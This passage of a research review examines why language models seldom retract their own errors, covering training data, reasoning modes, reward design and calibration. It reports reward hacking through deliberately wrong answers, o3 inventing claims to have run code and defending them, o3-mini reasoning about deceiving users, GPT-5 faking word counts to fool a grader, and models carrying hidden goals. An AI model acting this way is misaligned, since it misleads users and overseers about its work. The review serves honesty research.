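To show that missing corrections cause the failure, researchers would have to compare models trained on the same text with and without corrections. Ye and colleagues did this in their synthetic setting, where the models trained without retry data had never seen a correction. It is uncertain how closely ordinary pretraining text resembles that extreme. For real assistants, the closest comparison uses Tsui's stripped dataset, but it removes corrections from only a few thousand added examples and leaves the trillions of pretraining tokens unchanged. A much stronger experiment would filter corrections out of ordinary pretraining text and then count the model's retractions.

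### Why light fine-tuning failed in one study and worked in the other

The difference most likely comes from what the models had learned beforehand. In the synthetic experiment, the "go back" token meant nothing to a model trained only on correct solutions, so fine-tuning had to build the whole skill. The protein models were in the same position. Llama, however, had been trained on a large part of the internet, including at least some corrections, and Essential AI's tests on OLMo-2 showed that pretraining gives models the ability to continue sensibly after "Wait". Fine-tuning only had to make Llama use that ability more often.

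Tsui's results on the hardest problems, those in PRM800K-SC, fit this explanation. When its own response contained an error, Llama reached the right answer in 2.0% of cases. Appending "Wait" raised the original model's rate to 19.4%, and fine-tuning raised it to 23.2%. Fine-tuning thus helped only slightly more than adding one word, as one would expect if it mainly made an existing ability easier to trigger.

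Other work on models with ordinary pretraining also found that modest fine-tuning helps. *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction* reports that fine-tuning on a few examples reduced wavering between answers. In *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2025), changing the format of the fine-tuning data made models better at both keeping right answers and fixing wrong ones, compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Training on Yang and Jia's short verdicts on answers similarly improved retraction. The 2024 survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* had found that large-scale fine-tuning enables self-correction, and these results suggest that smaller amounts can help too.

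The two experiments also measure different things. Ye and colleagues counted correct answers to whole problems, where all the errors were the model's own and its average accuracy started at 91.8%. Tsui counted recoveries from planted errors, where Llama's recovery rate started near zero on two of the three sets. A fine-tuned model could retract steps much more often without solving more problems if it did so at the wrong moments or replaced one wrong step with another. The model that McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned to restart after steering restarted more often, but no more successfully.

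To test these explanations, Ye and colleagues could pretrain a model on solutions with a very low retry rate, such as one false start in 1,000 sentences, and then fine-tune it lightly with LoRA. If that succeeded, prior exposure would explain why light fine-tuning worked on Llama. If it still failed, the difference would more likely come from the size of the models or from what the two studies measured.

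### Reasoning models and the same weights in two modes

DeepSeek had already trained models in a similar way on a much larger scale. It fine-tuned several smaller models to imitate its reasoning model R1, a procedure called distillation. The training data included 600,000 of R1's reasoning traces, which were full of corrections. Tsui compared two of the distilled models, both built from versions of Llama, with the ordinary Llama assistants and found that the distilled models' blind spots were 84.1% smaller on average.

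| Blind spot | SCLI5 | GSM8K-SC | PRM800K-SC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 97% | 89% |
| R1 distillation, 8B | 49% | 13% | 1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46% | 69% | 32% |
| R1 distillation, 70B | 11% | −3% | −5% |

A negative blind spot means the model corrected errors slightly more often in its own response than in a user's message. The improvement also appeared outside Tsui's three sets, in a puzzle where people swap objects and the model has to track who holds what. There, Llama 3.3 70B recovered from 93% of errors in a user's message but only 13% in its own response. The distilled version recovered from 97% and 95%, respectively.

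Both 8B models started from the same pretrained Llama and differed only in their later training. A lack of corrections in the pretraining text therefore cannot fully explain why one has a large blind spot and the other a small one. At most, pretraining left a weakness that training on reasoning traces repaired and ordinary post-training did not.

Averaged over the three sets, training the 8B model on 600,000 long traces reduced its blind spot by about 77%, almost the same as training it on Tsui's 5,306 short ones. The extra data did improve its mathematics. The distilled model reached the right answer after an error in its own response in 60% of cases on GSM8K-SC and 49% on PRM800K-SC, compared with 36% and 23% for Tsui's model. On the trivial questions of SCLI5, it did worse (46% compared with 62%). Getting a model to look at an error again seems to take little training, while finding the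 right answer depends on how well it can solve the problem.

Alibaba's Qwen3 models allow an even closer comparison, because they use exactly the same weights with thinking on or off. These are the average shares of right answers over Tsui's three sets when the error stood in the model's own response:

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking off, with "Wait" added | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 12% | 87% | 84% |
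| Qwen3-32B | 5% | 79% | 89% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 10% | 86% | 85% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 33% | 86% | 88% |

Both modes use the same weights, so differences in knowledge, pretraining text or amount of training cannot explain the gap between them. The modes differ in the format of the conversation, which prompts the model either to work through the problem at length or to answer directly. Tsui suggests that the format triggers one of two writing patterns the model learned in post-training, and that training one model on both did not transfer the habit of correction from one to the other.

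Extra computation is probably not the main reason thinking mode helps, though it could help a model recover regardless of its habits. The "Wait" column shows that adding this one word with thinking off brought the models to roughly the same accuracy as thinking mode did. Nor did the models fail because they ran out of space. When Tsui raised the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, Qwen3-32B's accuracy on PRM800K-SC with thinking off went from 8.3% to 8.5%.

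Thinking models often began their continuation with a correction marker. After an error on GSM8K-SC, Qwen3-14B's most common first word was "Wait", which opened 38% of its continuations. On SCLI5, Microsoft's phi-4-reasoning-plus opened with "Wait" in 86% of cases, but all of Qwen3-14B's continuations began with "In". Some models can evidently recover without starting with a correction marker.

The Qwen3 results narrow the explanation from edited text. These models had learned from many examples of correction but still left most errors uncorrected when the format called for a direct answer. Including corrections somewhere in the training data is therefore not enough. A model seems to learn what usually follows an error in a particular kind of text. If direct answers in its training data never contain corrections, thousands of reasoning traces that do may have little effect on its direct answers.

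### Practice on the model's own mistakes

Exposure bias predicts that a model will improve with practice on its own mistakes, but most of the successful experiments above involved no such practice. The distilled Llama models learned from mistakes that R1 had made and corrected, and Ye and colleagues' models learned from false starts that a program had picked at random. Ye and colleagues' result is stronger evidence against exposure bias as the main cause, because their models got better at problems where all the errors were their own. However, the program's errors were of the same type as the models', so the experiment doesn't show whether corrections of quite different mistakes would have helped as much.

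Reward-based training without examples of correction seems to do little to make models retract errors openly. In Kou and colleagues' survey, nearly all the models that hardly ever wrote "wait" before this training still hardly ever wrote it afterwards.

One group of methods rewards correction. Nam and colleagues describe the best known, SCoRe, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2024. The model answers a question twice and earns a reward for improving on its first attempt. The training also keeps the first attempt close to what the original model would have written, because otherwise the model could earn the reward by making its first answer worse. The model produces its own first attempts throughout training, so it learns from the mistakes it currently makes. A fixed collection of corrections would gradually go out of date as the model changed. Ross and colleagues' DAgger had the same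 advantage over recordings of an expert.

Later methods differ in where the training signal comes from. Liu and colleagues (2025) train models in conversations where the only feedback is a message such as "Try again". Klissarov and colleagues (2026) have the model learn from exchanges between a teacher and a student, where the teacher has information the student lacks. Other researchers have had larger models correct the mistakes of smaller ones.

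All of these methods train a second attempt in a new turn, after something has prompted the model to reconsider. They could make a model much better at using an objection without making it more likely to correct itself partway through an answer. SCoRe's reward also doesn't distinguish between a second answer that is better because the model noticed what was wrong with the first and one that is better because the model solved the problem again and had better luck.

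### Rewarding right answers after planted errors

Nam and colleagues had found in earlier tests that models repeat wrong answers that appear in a conversation, so they trained three small models to answer correctly despite such errors. They put a wrong answer that the model had not produced into the conversation and rewarded the model if its own answer was right. For comparison, they gave the same models ordinary reward training without planted errors.

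They trained on one set of science questions and one set about people's thoughts and intentions, then tested on those two sets and four others. The averages below cover the three models and all six sets.

| Training | Accuracy after three wrong answers from the assistant | Accuracy after one wrong suggestion from the user |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 33% |
| Ordinary rewards | 41% | 33% |
| Rewards with planted errors | 56% | 52% |

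Nam and colleagues report these gains over ordinary reward training as 43% for the assistant's errors and 60% for the user's. Both are relative increases, and the averages in the table give 38% instead of 43% for the assistant's errors. The table also shows that ordinary reward training left the models almost as easy to mislead as before, even though they wrote their own answers throughout and were rewarded for the right ones. Practice on their own output was not enough when the training never presented them with a wrong answer.

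Individual gains varied widely around the average. Qwen3-4B did not improve at all on the logical and scientific questions, where it was already the best of the three models. Gemma 2 2B went from 0% to 57% on a set of questions about motives after three wrong answers from the assistant. In one case, the comparison with ordinary reward training makes the method look more effective than it was. When the user suggested a wrong answer, Qwen2.5-3B answered 72% of the science questions correctly before any training. Training with ordinary rewards somehow reduced this to 14%, and training with planted errors brought it to 92%. That is a gain of 77 points over ordinary reward training, but only 20 over the untrained model.

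The models in this experiment learned to disregard a wrong answer rather than retract it. Because training rewarded only their final answers, they had no reason to mention the error. The benefit also didn't carry over reliably when a model made several attempts at the same question and saw its own earlier failures. A model can recover from a planted error by using its original ability to solve the problem, but it often can't recover from its own errors this way, because the questions it gets wrong tend to be the ones it cannot solve.

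## Whether training rewards confidence over retraction

Much ordinary post-training, like Nam and colleagues' training on planted errors, gives a model no incentive to mention a mistake. It could even teach the model to keep a doubtful answer instead of withdrawing it, whether answers are scored against a known solution or by a reward model.

### How right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that models learn to guess, like students in an exam, because most tests give no more credit for "I don't know" than for a wrong answer. On those tests, however unsure a model is, its best guess is a better choice than "I don't know" because it has some chance of earning a point.

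"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used tests and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, has a language model score answers from 1 to 10. Its scoring guide may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented facts.

This argument is about tests of finished models, and Kalai and colleagues concede in a summary for OpenAI's website that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Evaluations have an indirect influence because developers choose training data and methods partly by how well the resulting models score. But much reinforcement learning also uses right-or-wrong checks as the reward, and the argument applies directly there.

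A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, appeared in *Nature* in 2026 with an experiment that put 4,326 short factual questions to four models from 2025. The researchers then tried a simple way to reduce errors by having each model answer twice, compare its two answers and say it doesn't know if they disagree. The percentages below are calculated from the reported scores.

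| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with the comparison | Wrong, with the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

GPT-5's rate of wrong answers fell by 30 percentage points, while its accuracy fell by 7. Most users would probably welcome that, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the change for all four models.

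The researchers also told the models the scoring rules for each question. The models declined to answer more often as the penalty for a mistake rose, but not often enough. With a penalty of three or nine points, all four models scored below zero without the comparison step, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" every time. Exam incentives therefore explain only part of their behavior. The models also overestimated their chances of being right, and changing the scoring rules would not correct that by itself.

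How often models guess also varies widely between developers. When Gemini 3 Pro did not get a question right, it gave a wrong answer roughly 97% of the time and declined to answer the rest. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figure was about 48%.

The developers of these models compete on much the same public tests, so right-or-wrong grading evidently doesn't make guessing inevitable. The figures also measure only whether a model answers when it lacks the relevant knowledge, so a model that rarely guesses could still defend the few errors it makes.

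### Withdrawing an answer and replacing it

Kalai and colleagues' argument is about a model that has not yet answered, so applying it to retraction is an inference, though a simple one. Suppose a model has written an answer that has a 20% chance of being right. It can keep the answer, withdraw it without giving another, or replace it with one that has a 50% chance of being right. The table shows the expected score for each choice when the penalty for a wrong final answer is zero, one or three points.

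| | No penalty | One point | Three points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the answer | 0.2 | −0.6 | −2.2 |
| Withdraw it and give none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Replace it with a better one | 0.5 | 0 | −1.0 |

Right-or-wrong grading, in the first column, discourages a model from withdrawing an answer when it has no better one, but encourages it to replace a bad answer with a better one, since that raises the expected score from 0.2 to 0.5. This makes it a poor explanation for the failures Tsui found with trivial questions, because a model that can work out 1 + 1 would have gained full marks by correcting the planted 3.

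A grader that checks only the final answer also gives the same reward for a silent correction as for one announced with "Wait, that's wrong". This may be why most of the models in Kou and colleagues' survey became much more accurate without starting to write "wait". Such a grader gives no credit for inventing support for a wrong answer either.

The incentives change when a language model reads the whole response and grades it. Kalai and colleagues note that such graders may occasionally mark an incorrect bluff as correct. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that a grader accepts 30% of wrong answers if they come with a convincing argument. Keeping the 20% answer and defending it would then earn

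0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44

while switching to the 50% answer and arguing for that would earn

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65

The model still scores higher by switching answers, but the advantage has shrunk from 0.30 to 0.21 points. If the grader also deducted 0.25 points for visibly switching, the model would score higher by defending its original answer. Rewards could therefore favour defence over correction, but only if graders are fairly easy to fool and penalise visible corrections.

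### Reward models and confident wording

Because reward models learn from people's preferences, they can come to favour a confident tone as well as correct content. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested this with RewardBench, a collection of paired answers in which the better answer of each pair is labelled. They added a random confidence score to each answer, either low (0 to 3) or high (7 to 10), so that advice on cleaning a car might end with "Confidence: 2".

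In one comparison, the two answers were identical except for their confidence scores. The reward models consistently favoured the higher score, which is reasonable when the answer is good, but they did so even when the answer was the worse one from the original pair. In another comparison, the better answer had a low score and the worse answer had a high one, and the reward models chose the worse answer much more often than they had without scores.

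Leng and colleagues also had models with seven or eight billion parameters answer multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge and state their confidence, both before and after preference training. Their stated confidence varied from question to question before the training but was nearly always at the top of the scale afterwards.

The training could also improve accuracy, so more confidence did not always mean more overconfidence. Llama 3 8B went from 72% to 76% correct on those questions, and the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy narrowed from 0.21 to 0.17. Across six sets of questions that it answered directly, the gap narrowed on four and widened on two. For Mistral 7B, the gap widened slightly on five of the six. Leng and colleagues' general claim that ordinary preference training worsened calibration is therefore too strong for Llama.

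Their better evidence comes from changing the reward. In one version, they removed the model's confidence score from its answer, had the reward model grade what was left, and then adjusted the grade:

r = r̂ + 2(r̂ − m)(s − 0.5)

Here r̂ is the grade without the confidence score, m is a running average of recent grades, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If an answer scores one point below average, claiming 90% confidence lowers the model's reward by 0.8 points, while claiming 10% raises it by 0.8. After training with this reward, Llama's gap on the everyday questions was 0.05 instead of 0.17, and its accuracy was slightly higher (77%). The way developers score confidence can therefore change how much confidence a model expresses.

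The bias persists in newer reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the one then at the top of a standard ranking. They compared answers phrased as "The answer is..." with answers phrased as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...". A good reward model should rank a plain correct answer first, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer. All five scored plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. Hedging the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%.

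The reward models seem to have had better information about correctness than their scores reflected. Fein and colleagues found and removed a direction in the activations that separated hedged from plain answers. The reward models then tended to score plain answers higher on questions where they could distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and hedged answers higher on questions where they couldn't, a difference the bias had hidden.

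Some of the reward for confidence comes from human raters. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that raters mark down expressions of uncertainty and are less likely to notice factual errors in assertive text. A reward model trained on their choices would then score a confidently defended mistake above an honest expression of doubt.

A reward model that penalises hedging could affect retraction too. But it might still give credit for a retraction such as "Wait, 13 × 751 is 9763", because that identifies a mistake, whereas "I'm not entirely sure" only adds doubt.

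### Visible corrections and polished answers

Tsui argues that people prefer polished responses to ones that contain corrections. To test this, researchers could give raters several responses to the same question, including one that is right from the start, one that makes a mistake and retracts it, and one that makes the same mistake and defends it. No such experiment appears to have been published. Running it on existing reward models would take little compute and would help show how much rewards contribute to models defending their errors.

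The closest test is in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025). The researchers had Gemini 2.0 Flash answer questions many times at a very high temperature. For each question, they paired a correct response that backtracked with a correct response that did not. The judges strongly preferred the response without backtracking, which was shorter.

This fits Tsui's argument, but the responses in each pair differed in length as well as in whether they backtracked. Many of the backtracks also may not have been retractions. In one example, the model begins a puzzle about who tells the truth, writes "Wait, this seems a bit confusing", and starts again in a different order without taking anything back. A reader could reasonably find that detour annoying. The test also compared only responses that ended up correct. It found that smooth answers beat messy ones, but it doesn't show whether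 correcting a mistake beats defending it.

A response that makes a mistake, explains it and starts again is longer than one that carries on, so a reward model that penalises length could score it lower even without penalising the correction itself. Older reward models favoured longer answers, and developers have tried to remove that preference. Fein and colleagues found that several recent ones have the opposite bias. They tested the models on correct solutions to school mathematics problems, each in a short version and a padded one, which averaged 171 and 477 words. The newer models were more likely to choose a wrong answer over the padded solution than over the short one.

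People seem to value some kinds of admission once they know that a chatbot was wrong. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) compared three styles of apology for invented facts, factual errors and bias. Participants liked a rote apology least for all three kinds of error. Of the comments from those who chose an explanatory apology, about half praised the explanation and 16% praised the acknowledgement of the mistake. But every option was an apology, so the results don't show whether people would have preferred an answer that never drew attention to its mistake. Raters who don't notice a mistake will see only that one response is confident and the other retracts an earlier claim.

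### Paying models to be honest about doubt

If ordinary rewards favour confidence, developers can change them, but a badly designed reward for honesty can make a model answer wrongly on purpose. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied rewards for a model that gives an answer and a confidence c between 0 and 1. The model receives f(c) if the answer is right and g(c) if it is wrong.

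One common choice is f(c) = ln c for right answers and g(c) = ln(1 − c) for wrong ones, where c is the stated confidence. For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence matches the true chance of being right. But a model with a 50% chance of being right averages at best −0.69 by answering honestly, while it gets −0.01 if it deliberately gives a wrong answer and states a confidence of 1%. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking, and found that it can happen in training on realistic sets of questions.

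They list three properties that prevent it. Confidence must raise the reward for right answers and lower it for wrong ones, an honest statement of confidence must earn the most, and a better chance of being right must always be worth more. One reward with all three, which other researchers had proposed earlier, is

f(c) = 1 − (1 − c)² and g(c) = −c²

An honest model with a chance p of being right earns p² on average. For the model that has written an answer with a 20% chance, the expected rewards are:

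| Choice | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Keep the answer and claim 90% confidence | −0.45 |
| Withdraw the answer (scored as wrong with zero confidence) | 0 |
| Keep the answer and admit to 20% confidence | 0.04 |
| Replace it with a 50% answer and admit to 50% | 0.25 |

Under this reward, keeping the doubtful answer and sounding sure of it scores worst. Withdrawing the answer still scores slightly lower than keeping it and admitting the doubt, but that is harmless if the user sees the 20%. Rewards of this type are closely related to Kalai and colleagues' proposal to deduct points for wrong answers. Tan and colleagues prove that, apart from fixed bonuses, these rewards average the score over a range of penalties.

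In Tan and colleagues' experiments on mathematics and on questions about supplied texts, rewards with these properties resisted hacking. The researchers could also make models lean towards overconfidence or underconfidence by changing which mistake was penalized more. This supports the view that rewards shape how confident a model claims to be. But the reward depends on a single number attached to the answer, so a model could defend a mistake for several paragraphs, state a confidence of 20% at the end and still receive the full reward for honesty.

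Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, came closer to rewarding retraction itself. They used labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web, to train probes to find factual claims in Gemma 3 12B's output and estimate whether each was invented. When the probes flagged a claim, a program prompted Gemma in a separate context to choose whether to maintain, retract or correct it, and to write any text needed. Further probes assessed whether the retraction or correction dealt with the problem, and their output determined the reward.

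With this monitoring in place, the trained model was 58% less likely to hallucinate than the original. Prasad and colleagues divide the reduction into three parts:

- 10 points came from the model inventing less in the first place.
- 13 points came from retractions and corrections that resolved the flagged claims.
- 35 points came from putting those retractions and corrections into the answer as Gemma was writing it.

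The largest part of the reduction suggests that a visible retraction can reduce later errors even when the original mistake stays in the context. The earlier experiments left errors in the context but did not test whether retracting them helped. However, probes triggered Gemma to reconsider, so the training did not show that rewards can make a model interrupt itself. When the researchers left the corrections out of the answer, the total reduction fell to 31%. The original Gemma, with no reward training, achieved about the same reduction when it had the same monitoring and its corrections were added to the text.

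### Work that o3 claimed to have done

Reports from real use show how a model might learn to defend false claims, although they can't isolate the cause. In April 2025 the research organisation Transluce described conversations with a pre-release version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The model had no tool for running code but often claimed to have run it, in one case on a laptop outside ChatGPT. When users questioned these claims, o3 frequently defended them by inventing more details.

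Transluce suggested several causes. One is that training may have rewarded only correct final answers, in which case o3 would have received no reward for admitting that it couldn't do a task. Another possible cause is that OpenAI's system removes o3's reasoning after each turn. When a user asks how o3 got an answer, the model no longer has a record of what it did, so it has to say that it doesn't know or make up an account. Its earlier message claiming that it ran code is still in the conversation.

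Other commentators have disagreed about whether o3 learned this from graders. Some think it is what would happen if a language model had graded o3's answers against a list of requirements, since a response that says "I ran the tests" may get credit for a requirement the grader cannot check. They point out that o3 has also cheated openly on programming tasks, which suggests that cheating was often rewarded during training.

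On the other view, o3 was improvising the part of a person. It sometimes claimed to have done something over a weekend, which would be an ordinary remark from a human colleague with the same task. The claim also wouldn't help to please the user, who would rather have the answer in 36 seconds. This view is close to Douglas and colleagues' account, in which a model continues text as its apparent author would.

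The two views are compatible. A model could learn in pretraining to write like someone who has done the work, and graders could then strengthen the habit by failing to mark it down. Graders could have this effect even when the claim is useless to the user, because training can reinforce a trait that accompanies high-scoring answers without raising the score itself. Comparing checkpoints would help distinguish the two influences. If graders taught the behaviour, claims of invented work should become more common during reward training, especially on tasks graded by a language model. If the model is role-playing someone who has done the work, such claims should already be common in the base model.

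Halstead and Westover describe a related case in which they asked o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, for the output of a piece of code and insisted that it carry out every step exactly. They found that on difficult requests, the model's reasoning often showed an intention to deceive the user about the work. They suggest that this may follow from deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training models to reason about written rules before answering. If they are right, a model can learn to make false claims about its work from training meant to make it follow the rules.

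A comment in the online discussion *Why is o1 so deceptive* suggests another way training could lead models to defend errors. Training a model's reasoning to agree with its answer can improve the answer, but it can also produce reasoning that justifies a bad answer the model was going to give anyway. In that case the reward would produce the pressure toward self-consistency, and the two would be hard to tell apart as causes.

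These cases also differ from retraction as studied in experiments. Users challenged o3 in a new turn, so its replies show a refusal to concede more than a failure to correct itself within a response. The false statements were also about its own actions, which factual knowledge could not help it check once its reasoning was no longer available.

### Admitting a mistake on request

If a model hides mistakes because admitting them lowers its score, then removing that penalty should make it admit them more often. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) reports a test of this idea with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers, a system message prompts it for a confession, in which it lists the instructions the answer should have followed, judges whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the confession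 for honesty and completeness. That score does not affect the reward for the answer, so the model is not penalized for admitting a fault.

In one example, a model was asked to write a letter from a chef in sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. It wrote in its reasoning that exact counts would be hard and settled for an approximation. It then put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, as though it had counted. In the confession, it admitted that it had not met the requirement. OpenAI interprets the false counts as an attempt to trick the grader. They are also a small case of defending an error, since they only serve to support the claim that the letter follows the rules.

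On tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, including those with no violation, so it doesn't measure how often the model confessed after breaking an instruction. The model would have failed to confess 22% of its violations if it had broken instructions in 20% of cases, but only 5.5% if it had broken them in 80%.

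OpenAI also trained the model with a weak grader that it could fool. The model got better at fooling the grader while its answers got worse, but its confessions became more accurate, even though the same grader scored them. OpenAI attributes this to honest accounts usually being easier to write than coherent false ones. The model learned to cheat in its answers while learning to admit it in its confessions, which is evidence that separating the two rewards matters.

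The experiment therefore supports the view that rewards can make a model answer less honestly than it is able to. It is weaker evidence about why models fail to retract errors. OpenAI found that almost all the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, such as an ambiguous instruction or a mistake the model hadn't noticed. Rewarding honesty doesn't help in those cases, and Yang and Jia's results suggest that models don't notice many of their factual errors while writing.

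A model also confesses only when asked. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4, which had no training in confession, rejected most of its false claims when asked about them separately, so asking alone can reveal a good deal. To retract a claim, the model must question it unprompted, in the middle of an answer that is still rewarded in the usual way. The confession's reward does not encourage that. OpenAI describes confessions as a way to reveal bad behaviour, not prevent it.

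However, training a model to admit one kind of fault can make it more willing to admit others. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes an earlier method that trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. The models also became more willing to admit to hidden goals that researchers had given them. Both that method and confessions change the weights that produce the model's ordinary answers, so the habit of admitting faults could in principle spread to those answers. Researchers could test this by counting unprompted retractions in a model's ordinary answers before and after it learns to confess.
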